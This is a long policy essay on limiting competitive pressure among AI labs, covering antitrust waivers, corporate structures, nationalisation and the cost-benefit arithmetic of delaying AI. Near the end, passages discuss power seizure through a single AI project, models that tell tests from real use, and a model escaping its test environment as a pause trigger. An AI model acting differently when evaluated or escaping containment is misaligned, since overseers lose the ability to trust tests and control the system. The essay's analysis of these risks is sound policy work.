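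Officials can supervise agreements better when there are fewer of them. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve agreements between competitors in an emergency, and the government used it to coordinate pandemic medical supplies in 2020. A government official sponsors each agreement, antitrust officials may attend the meetings, and the participants keep full records. Before approval, the attorney general has to find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Each agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. A pause among a handful of labs would fit this procedure better than the codes of 1933 would have, though the president would have to want a pause.

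Expiry dates are worth having because antitrust exemptions are hard to end without them. Congress gave insurance companies a broad exemption in 1945 and has since withdrawn it only for health insurance, in 2021.

### What to ask about a proposed waiver

The Banks-Schiff bill is the most detailed proposal so far, so it makes a useful trial for a checklist.

| Question | A reassuring answer | The Banks-Schiff bill |
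|---|---|---|
| What may the companies agree on? | A named danger and a measurable limit, with no ceiling on precautions and no talk of prices | Any delay or limit aimed at the listed dangers |
| How long does it last? | A fixed term, renewable only on new evidence | No expiry date |
| Who attends? | Antitrust officials at every meeting, and any competitor willing to accept the terms | Whoever the companies choose |
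| What do they publish? | The members, the limit and the reasons, without technical secrets | Nothing, and the Justice Department must keep their notices from the public |
| Who can end it? | A regulator, quickly, and any member that wants to leave | A court, if the attorney general or a private plaintiff sues |

The bill handles the burden of proof well, because companies that wanted its protection would have to show that they acted for safety. Secrecy is a weakness, because a competitor or customer who never learned of an agreement could not challenge it, which would leave the attorney general as almost the only check. Companies would have to give notice before they act, but they would not have to wait for a reply.

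Its wording also has a gap. The clause that rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts applies only to exchanges of information, not to agreements to delay. A court would probably catch a disguised price agreement under the purpose test, but Congress could remove the doubt by applying the clause to both.

The first of the five questions deserves the most attention, because the limit should be one that outsiders can measure. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance, according to The New Indian Express. Labs could promise to keep to Amodei's 60-day waiting period, and on-site evaluators could check the dates. A promise to "slow recursive self-improvement" would be almost impossible to check, and it would give the companies a reason to keep meeting to discuss what it meant.

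## Reduce the number of competitors, own them publicly or limit their profits

Under common rules and agreements, the same companies still compete for the same profits, so each gains by getting around the limits. Other proposals would cap those profits, reduce the number of competitors or change who owns them. Some need only a change to a company's founding documents, while the most ambitious would replace the market economy.

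### Safety written into the company

The directors of a *public benefit corporation* must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. The status protects directors who give up profit for safety but does little to require it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors over how they balance these interests, so the people an accident might hurt cannot. A company can also drop the status, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2024, according to CNBC.

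OpenAI once had a stronger restraint. The company began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was there so that the company would not chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

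Suppose a lab could launch a powerful system now, with a 60 percent chance of success and a 40 percent chance of an accident that destroys the company. If it waited a year, the chance of success would be 90 percent, but rivals would have taken much of the market. Its investors' total returns are capped at $1 trillion.

| | Value if it succeeds | Investors' expected return, no cap | Investors' expected return, with cap | Nonprofit's expected share |
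|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | $5 trillion | $3 trillion | $600 billion | $2.4 trillion |
| Wait a year | $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $900 billion | $900 billion |

With the cap, investors would rather wait. But the nonprofit would now gain most from launching, so the cap helps only if the nonprofit's directors care more about safety than about the money a launch would give them to spend on good causes.

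OpenAI dropped its profit cap in its October 2025 restructuring. In a letter that OpenAI published that May, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not with many strong companies. This is backwards as an argument about safety, since in most models of racing more rivals make it more tempting to go too fast. But it is a strong argument about fundraising, because investors who can buy uncapped shares in a rival have little reason to accept capped ones. SoftBank could have cut its promised $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not converted, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

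OpenAI's nonprofit gave up the profits above the cap in exchange for shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). It still appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can veto decisions about safety. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* judges the result a win on governance compared with an earlier plan, but "an enormous loss on the profit caps".

OpenAI's other unusual restraint was a promise, in its 2018 Charter, to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. It addresses a real danger, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team that knows it is behind takes the most risk. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, and its shareholders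 would lose a great deal if it stopped competing.

The promise survived the restructuring along with the rest of the Charter, according to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, which is critical of the change. Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise in *Our principles*. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve safety problems before going further, but this commits the company to much less than the promise does.

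### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic relies on a trust rather than a profit cap. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company, who elect a majority of its directors. The trustees can remove those directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* A large enough majority of shareholders can overrule the trust, and the required majority grows over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

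In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) found only three companies that let self-appointed guardians override profit-seeking investors to pursue a mission that conflicts with profit. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board power over the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli distributor's licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value and gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

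OpenAI was the second case. Its nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, apparently in part over safety. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman returned within days, and all but one of the original directors left the board. Several leading safety researchers later left too, some to start competing companies. In both cases the guardians hurt investors and ended up further from their own goal.

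Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's shareholder override makes this kind of disaster less likely, but also makes the trustees less likely to use their power at all. They add that guardians at one or two companies achieve little if others take the opportunities those companies give up. Two failures are too few to condemn the design, and OpenAI's board might have lost under any legal structure, since a lab is worth little without its staff. But this dependence on staff seriously limits guardians, because employees paid partly in shares lose money when a lab slows down.

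Anthropic kept the trust when it went public, and the founders' controlling share stops outside investors from pushing the company to hurry. But each founder also owned about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the November 30 closing price, each founder's shares were worth about $26 billion, or about $5 billion after the 80 percent that each has pledged to give away. Outsiders also cannot tell how secure the trust is. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blog post from shortly before the filing, notes that the trust agreement is not public and must contain the rules for dissolving the trust, since the company's certificate of incorporation does not.

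### Fewer labs

Reuters reported that OpenAI's board also approached Amodei about merging with Anthropic during the 2023 crisis, and that he declined. A merger removes a rival and gives the combined company more to lose. Suppose three labs are worth $150 billion each, and each has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that would destroy it. The $200 million safety programme would save each lab's owners an expected $75 million a year, so none would buy it. If the three merged into one lab worth $450 billion, the programme would save its owners an expected $225 million a year, so they would buy it.

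Gan's formula gives a similar result for speed, because a lab with no rivals would accept a delay as readily as labs under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can leave society better off in some markets. But the merged lab still ignores the harm to everyone else, so it would refuse the programme if it cost $250 million, even though it would prevent $500 million of expected damage.

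A government could go further and license a single lab, keep rivals out and set its prices. Before the First World War, Theodore Vail, who ran the telephone company AT&T, made the classic case for this, arguing that one regulated system would serve the public better than several competing ones. Protected profits would give the lab a high charter value, and the regulator could let it charge customers enough to cover its safety spending, since no rival could undercut it.

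A monopolist can use safety claims to protect its monopoly. AT&T forbade customers to attach anyone else's equipment to its telephones, saying that it might harm the service. In the 1950s it enforced this rule against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the receiver so that people nearby could not overhear. The federal regulator sided with AT&T until a court overruled it in 1956. A protected AI lab could likewise describe every newcomer as dangerous, and a regulator with only one lab to learn from would struggle to disagree. Protected profits also don't guarantee that a company will take care, as TEPCO's neglected sea wall shows.

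### Government stakes

*Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June that both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were interested in the US government owning part of AI companies. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) described one version, a "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting in July that leading AI companies each hand over 5 percent.

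Trump has since said "I might" when asked about the government taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the precedent of Intel, where the government paid $8.9 billion for a stake of about 9.9 percent and took no board seat.

A small government stake in AI companies would serve its main purpose of sharing out their profits, but it would do little to reduce the danger and might increase it. An owner with 5 percent and no board seat can't order a company to slow down. The government would also gain whenever AI companies became more valuable. If its stakes were worth $100 billion and a strict safety law would cut their value by a fifth, passing the law would cost the Treasury $20 billion.

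A *golden share* gives its holder special rights over particular decisions. It would be more useful if those rights included stopping a training run. The US government already holds a golden share in US Steel. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, opposes both government stakes and golden shares in AI companies. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* quotes him as saying "We don't want government to get in the middle".

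Companies may also welcome government involvement as a way to shift their legal liabilities and strengthen their finances. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of inviting government involvement for these reasons. Palantir sells software to the government, so Karp is hardly neutral, but his concern is reasonable because investors who expect a government rescue worry less about accidents.

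### National projects and a CERN for AI

Nationalisation would replace private investors with the state. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it cannot be left to oligarchs. A government lab could delay a model for a year without losing customers. The state might not need to buy the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a project that monopolised the necessary computing power could in effect ban large training runs everywhere else.

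The main objection is that the race would continue between countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states might see a national project as a threat and respond by racing or threatening conflict. It favours a partnership led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would train the most advanced models at one shared cluster. That would put several governments in charge and make misuse harder, but it would still exclude China. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* says the case for centralising depends partly on how much China would speed up in response.

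A joint international laboratory is meant to remove that rivalry as well. *Who's Driving?* (2025) takes CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one of its models because CERN's members share equipment too expensive for any one of them. CERN's convention also rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. An AI laboratory could not safely publish everything, and its members would have much more to gain than CERN's do by keeping a better project at home.

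In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, in which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage. The United States would give up its bombs only after inspections were in place, the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first, and the talks failed. International projects in particle physics avoided this dispute because nobody expected their discoveries to have military value.

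### Degrowth and democratic planning

Degrowth writers think reforming particular companies doesn't remove the pressure to grow. In *Less Is More* (2020), the anthropologist Jason Hickel argues that companies have to keep growing because investors will otherwise move their money to companies that do. He wants rich countries to make planned cuts to their use of energy and materials, for example by reducing advertising, ending planned obsolescence and shrinking the most destructive industries. A shorter working week would share out the remaining work.

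The philosopher Kohei Saito argues in *Slow Down* (2024) that capitalism is the root cause of the climate crisis. He wants workers and communities to run production together and make what people need instead of what sells. He expects democratic workplaces to make decisions more slowly and sees this as an advantage. He borrows from André Gorz a distinction between technologies that people can control together and ones, such as nuclear power, that need secrecy and central control. That distinction would give him reason to reject a secret national AI project as well as a private one.

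Pat Devine's *Democracy and Economic Planning* (1988) proposes a more detailed mechanism. Companies would go on selling goods, but they would no longer decide alone on major investments. Workers, consumers, affected communities and the competing companies themselves would negotiate over which new plants to build. Applied to AI, this would mean that no lab could build a larger data centre just because its rival was building one, and the people living with the risk would have a say in the decision.

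Critics of degrowth question how much it would reduce emissions and how strong the evidence for it is. The economist Robert Pollin calculated in 2018 that shrinking the world economy by 10 percent would, by itself, cut carbon emissions by only 10 percent. *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (Savin and van den Bergh, 2024) examined 561 studies and classed almost 90 percent as opinion rather than analysis. Supporters have since published a more substantial case in *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people could live well without economic growth.

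Degrowth would also reduce some catastrophic risks more than others. Using less fossil fuel directly reduces climate risk, but a laboratory that grows dangerous germs needs hardly any energy or materials, so a smaller economy could still contain one. Even data centres, which use a great deal of power, would not be made safe by shrinking them. Devine's planning bodies could address such dangers if they covered every serious competitor. If they covered only one country, projects abroad might catch up, as with any other national limit.

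### Disasters without a competitor

All the stronger proposals assume that an organization free of competition would be more careful, and the Soviet Union is the obvious place to test this. The Chernobyl nuclear power station had no commercial rivals or shareholders, yet one of its reactors exploded during a safety test on April 26, 1986. Engineers had seen at another Soviet plant in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power, but Chernobyl's operators did not know this. The state's own demand for power also put the plant under pressure to keep producing, and the test was delayed until the night shift because the regional grid needed electricity the previous afternoon.

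Seven years earlier, in April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so the laboratory could not openly report its mistakes or learn from other people's.

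The laboratory still faced competition, because it was part of an arms race. Soviet scientists later said they had believed the Americans also had a secret programme. This is strong evidence that public ownership does not end racing, but weaker evidence about public bodies in peaceful fields.

Saito would answer that the Soviet Union merely replaced capitalists with bureaucrats and was never the democratic system he has in mind. That is fair, but democracies have their own problem. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared government spending with the results of American presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. An official deciding on the $200 million programme would be spending money this year to prevent something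 voters would probably never know about. The voters in the study could at least see floods and storms, but few could judge the precautions in a secret laboratory.

A government can usually pay for far more damage than any company, but it can also refuse to. In 1947, fertilizer made under a US government programme exploded in the port of Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that the victims could not sue, because the law barred claims over the government's policy decisions. Congress chose to compensate them two years later.

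### Why the US Navy's reactors have been safe

Publicly run systems can nevertheless be extremely safe. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors at sea since 1955, for thousands of reactor-years, without a reactor accident that harmed the public. The Soviet Navy, also public, had several serious accidents, including an explosion during refuelling in 1985 that killed ten people. Like the operators of Fukushima and neighbouring Onagawa, the two navies were the same kind of organization but had very different safety records.

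Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American naval reactor programme for more than thirty years, personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors and had captains write to him about problems on their ships. Since 1982 the director's term has been eight years, longer than a president can usually expect to stay in office, so a director is likely to still be there when a neglected fault causes trouble. The programme also had many similar reactors to learn from, and could shut down a bad one without losing the rest.

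An AI project could copy the long term, the careful selection and the reporting, but not easily the decades of experience with a stable technology. The American record also depended partly on one unusually demanding admiral, and a law cannot provide such a person.

### Control of a single project

Merging projects would also concentrate power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that someone who seizes a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do their work without being able to refuse. A leader who controlled the only powerful AI project might need very little help. A private company could also try to seize power, but rivals with similar systems could notice the attempt and resist it.

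A single project could therefore reduce accidents and still increase the total danger. If it cut the chance of a catastrophic accident from 10 to 5 percent but created a 6 percent chance that someone would use it to take over the country, the single project would be the worse choice, assuming the two outcomes were equally bad.

Legal arrangements matter as much as ownership. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress split the agency because the two jobs conflicted, and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A government AI project would similarly need inspectors who do not answer to the person running it, and courts and legislators with enough information to object. Sharing control among several governments, as in the allied partnership, would make a takeover harder still, because anyone attempting one would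 need accomplices in more than one country.

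## Weigh what restraint costs against the risk it removes

Restraint takes money or time, and it lowers the chance of a disaster. To compare the two, an analyst needs a common unit. Some costs are already in dollars, such as the higher prices customers pay if a safety agreement turns into a cartel. Lives are not, so governments use the *value of a statistical life*, the total a group would pay to prevent one death among them when nobody knows whose it would be. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $10 million.

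US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million, cutting a person's chance of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Most of the evidence for this value comes from much smaller risks, such as those workers accept for extra pay in dangerous jobs, and people facing a large risk cannot pay more than they have, so it is sensible to repeat any calculation with a lower value.

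Some precautions are so cheap that the exact size of the risk hardly matters. The $200 million programme is worth its cost if it prevents 20 expected deaths a year, or cuts each American's yearly chance of death by about 1 in 17 million. Estimates of risk matter much more when the proposal is to delay a technology for a year or to spend a noticeable share of national income.

### How much to spend on safety

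In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates what share of income people should spend on reducing that risk. He assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People in the model care only about their own lives. Jones finds that they should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

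The best amount to spend depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is half as large, and to 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also give some weight to future generations. Jones ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the average was 8.1 percent. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

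But spending the headline 15.8 percent of GDP would cost about four times what it is worth at Jones's own value of life. It would cost about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over the ten years, to remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about $33,000. His formula appears to weigh one year of lost consumption, instead of ten, against the lives saved.

The value of life gives a more reliable test. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1 percent risk. Under Jones's baseline assumption about how well spending works, it would cut the chance by only 0.033 points. But 1 percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, and the first few billion would probably do far more good per dollar than the last few. Nobody has measured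 how much spending on this scale would reduce the risk.

### How much danger faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In one example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so a 1 percent risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so they should continue with AI. If the risk is 2 percent, the equivalent loss is 12 percent and they should stop at once. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up".

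People who carry on should stop at some point, because life becomes more valuable as they get richer. How soon depends on *γ*, which also appeared in the interest rate formula and measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, at a total risk of one in three. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent.

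A second version of the model has a single moment of danger, when people first adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| *γ* | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | AI brings unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
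| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When *γ* is 2, even unlimited consumption justifies little risk, because consumption can raise well-being only so far. On a scale where death is 0 and life at today's American consumption is 6, unlimited consumption would score 7. The gains from longer lives have no such limit in the model, so a person who expects AI to cure diseases should accept much more risk than one who expects it only to raise incomes.

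The choice in this version is between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows for a pause and for growth without advanced AI, and finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### What delay costs people alive today

About 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, many people who die during a delay would have lived had it come sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases his case against long delays mainly on these deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

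Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that after a successful AI launch they would live about 1,400 years because everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once then gives people more expected years of life unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would be 33 percent.

Waiting makes sense if the danger is falling fast enough. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying in the next year, so a year's wait has to lower the risk from AI by roughly that much. Bostrom's best delays, with no discounting of later years, are:

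| How fast safety work cuts the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | None | None |
| 10% a year | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% a year | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

These delays become longer if people care less about distant years. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 8 months become 2.6 years.

Bostrom thinks the most useful pause would be a short one, after a lab has a system capable of superintelligence but before the lab fully deploys it, because researchers could then study the actual system. In many of his scenarios it is best to hurry until that point. He adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives them priority should wait less.

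A badly designed pause could also increase the danger. Bostrom warns that work might move to military projects. Chips and better methods might also accumulate while training stops, so progress would be unusually fast when the pause ends.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, adds the economic benefits, such as faster growth and a greater variety of products for billions of people. He rejects giving these up for the sake of people in the far future. He argues that nobody would accept a devastating war just because someone had calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years.

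### People who have not been born

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive now and adds up their expected years of life. Critics have pointed out that it would also approve a launch certain to kill 97 percent of those people if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and doubts that he will reach 65 if the race continues. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speed "abhorrent".

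Counting future people nearly reverses the answer. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A year's delay would lose one millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in a million. By the same reasoning, cutting the chance by one percentage point would justify waiting 10,000 years.

Shulman and Thornley object in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot act on an argument that would require so much of voters. They also think governments don't need the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

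Barnett objects that we can't foresee effects so far ahead. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* answers that extinction is an exception, because a country with no people left has a very predictable future. That is a good reply, but it applies only to extinction. Humanity would probably recover from a disaster that killed a million people, and we couldn't predict the disaster's effects a thousand years later.

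Living people also care about what happens after they die, but Bostrom's main calculation leaves this out. In his reply to another comment, he accepts that people have such preferences and says the view he modelled is perhaps one component of a more plausible one.

Giving the future more weight can favour either caution or risk-taking. In Jones's model with unlimited consumption and a *γ* of 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if death rates stay the same. If AI halves death rates, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because the population grows faster forever when people live longer and keep having children at the same rate. Even in a simpler example where the population just doubles, Jones finds that someone who doesn't discount the future should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. A reader who thinks preventing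 extinction matters more than enlarging the population should give these results little weight.

### The smallest fall in risk that justifies a year's delay

For people alive today, we can work out a break-even point in three steps:

- *What the delay costs.* If AI would add 2 percentage points a year to growth, a year's delay leaves people about 2 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so the delay costs each of them about $1,120 a year. If AI would add 10 points, it costs $5,600 a year.
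- *What extinction costs.* A life worth $10 million with 40 years left is worth $250,000 a year. Using $5 million instead, it is worth $125,000.
- *The break-even.* Dividing the first cost by the second gives the smallest fall in the chance of extinction that makes the delay worthwhile.

| Extra growth from AI | Life valued at $10 million | Life valued at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 0.45 percentage points | 0.9 |
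| 10 points a year | 2.2 | 4.5 |

The figures in the second row are probably too high, because after twenty years of such growth people would be several times richer, and losing a tenth of their consumption would hurt them less.

Lost medical progress raises the break-even. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, a year's delay lowers each person's chance of survival by half a percentage point, so every figure in the table rises by 0.5. On Bostrom's assumptions, every figure rises by about 2.4. The increase also depends on age, because a healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying in a given year and an 80-year-old about 5 percent.

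A shorter delay needs a proportionally smaller reduction in risk to be worthwhile. Gould and Bostock expect Amodei's proposed 60-day waiting period to delay superintelligence by 126 days. That delay would need to cut the risk by about 0.15 to 1.5 percentage points, before counting medical benefits.

Whether a year's delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how large the risk was to begin with. If the risk was 1 percent, a year of research that halved it would remove 0.5 percentage points, enough only in the least demanding of the four cases. If it was 20 percent, removing a quarter of it, or 5 percentage points, would be enough in all four. Gan's extra year would easily be worthwhile because it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, but that result assumes an initial risk of 75 percent.

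The calculation covers only accidents that kill everyone. If an accident were certain to kill a million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's chance of dying from it would be 1 in 8,000, which is below all the break-even points. Delaying the whole technology for a year would lose far more than preventing that accident would save, and a narrower precaution would be better.

### A rival abroad

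These calculations assume that AI arrives a year later everywhere. If only American labs slow down, a foreign lab might build it first with fewer precautions.

Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from an American system from 20 to 15 percent, and a rival's system would carry a 30 percent risk. If only the first system to arrive matters, the delay reduces the risk as long as the rival has less than a one in three chance of overtaking because of it. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as a catastrophe even if it caused none should accept the delay only if that chance is below one in ten.

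The chance of being overtaken depends on the size of the lead. President Trump put the US lead at one to two years in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports Anthropic's view that the United States could have a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped China from getting around its controls. A delay of 126 days would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead that long. The claim that any restraint hands over the lead is therefore wrong if the lead is as long as Trump says, but much stronger if it is only a few months.

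Governments can also lengthen the lead while labs slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most important factor the United States can control. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its chip limits, including on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it gains from these limits, but they would still make a delay safer.

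The rival's actions during the delay matter as much. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to copy their abilities. Labs that depend on copying would slow down somewhat without new models to copy. A rival could also erase the lead at once by stealing a finished model, so time spent on better security may protect the lead more than it shortens it.

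An agreement would help most, because both sides could slow down without losing ground. At their September summit in Washington, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

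None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, but also that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead. For now, anyone judging an American delay should assume that Chinese labs will keep going as fast as they can. The talks could still make a joint slowdown easier later, because governments that already report accidents to each other have a channel for discussing it.

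### Deciding without a good estimate of the risk

Even eliminating a 0.1 percent risk would not justify a year's delay in any of the four cases, but halving a 10 percent risk would justify it in all of them. Accident records and surveys of researchers cannot show whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so governments face the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described.

Outside evaluators, better security and monitoring of internal models are inexpensive enough to be worthwhile at almost any plausible level of risk. They can go ahead without waiting for a decision about delay, and they also produce the evidence needed to make that decision.

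For more burdensome steps, it matters whether a mistake can be undone. A regulator can lift a waiting period in a day, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When two options have similar expected harm, the one that is easier to reverse is better. Pauses can also be hard to reverse. Bostrom fears that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, so a pause needs an expiry date.

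Basing the launch date on test results can work better than fixing it in advance. Bostrom models a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous a system is and tests it each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 50 percent risk fails half of the tests, and one with a 1 percent risk fails one in a hundred. The best rule is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

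If the two systems seem equally likely at first, one failure raises the chance that the system is the dangerous one to 98 percent. One pass lowers it only to 34 percent, and it takes five passes to bring it down to about 3 percent. So one failure should stop a launch, but approval should require more than one pass. These figures assume that the tests are independent and that the system behaves normally in them, which is doubtful when models can often tell a test from real use.

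Bostrom warns that testing is useful only if the people in charge let the results determine whether work continues. They are more likely to do so if they set *triggers* beforehand, which are the results that will stop the work. A useful trigger is an event that outsiders can confirm, such as a model escaping its test environment or reaching a named level of skill at cyberattacks. The rule should also specify who can declare that a trigger has occurred, what must stop, and what evidence will allow work to resume. A lab will argue about all of these once it has a valuable model waiting, so it should settle them before training begins.
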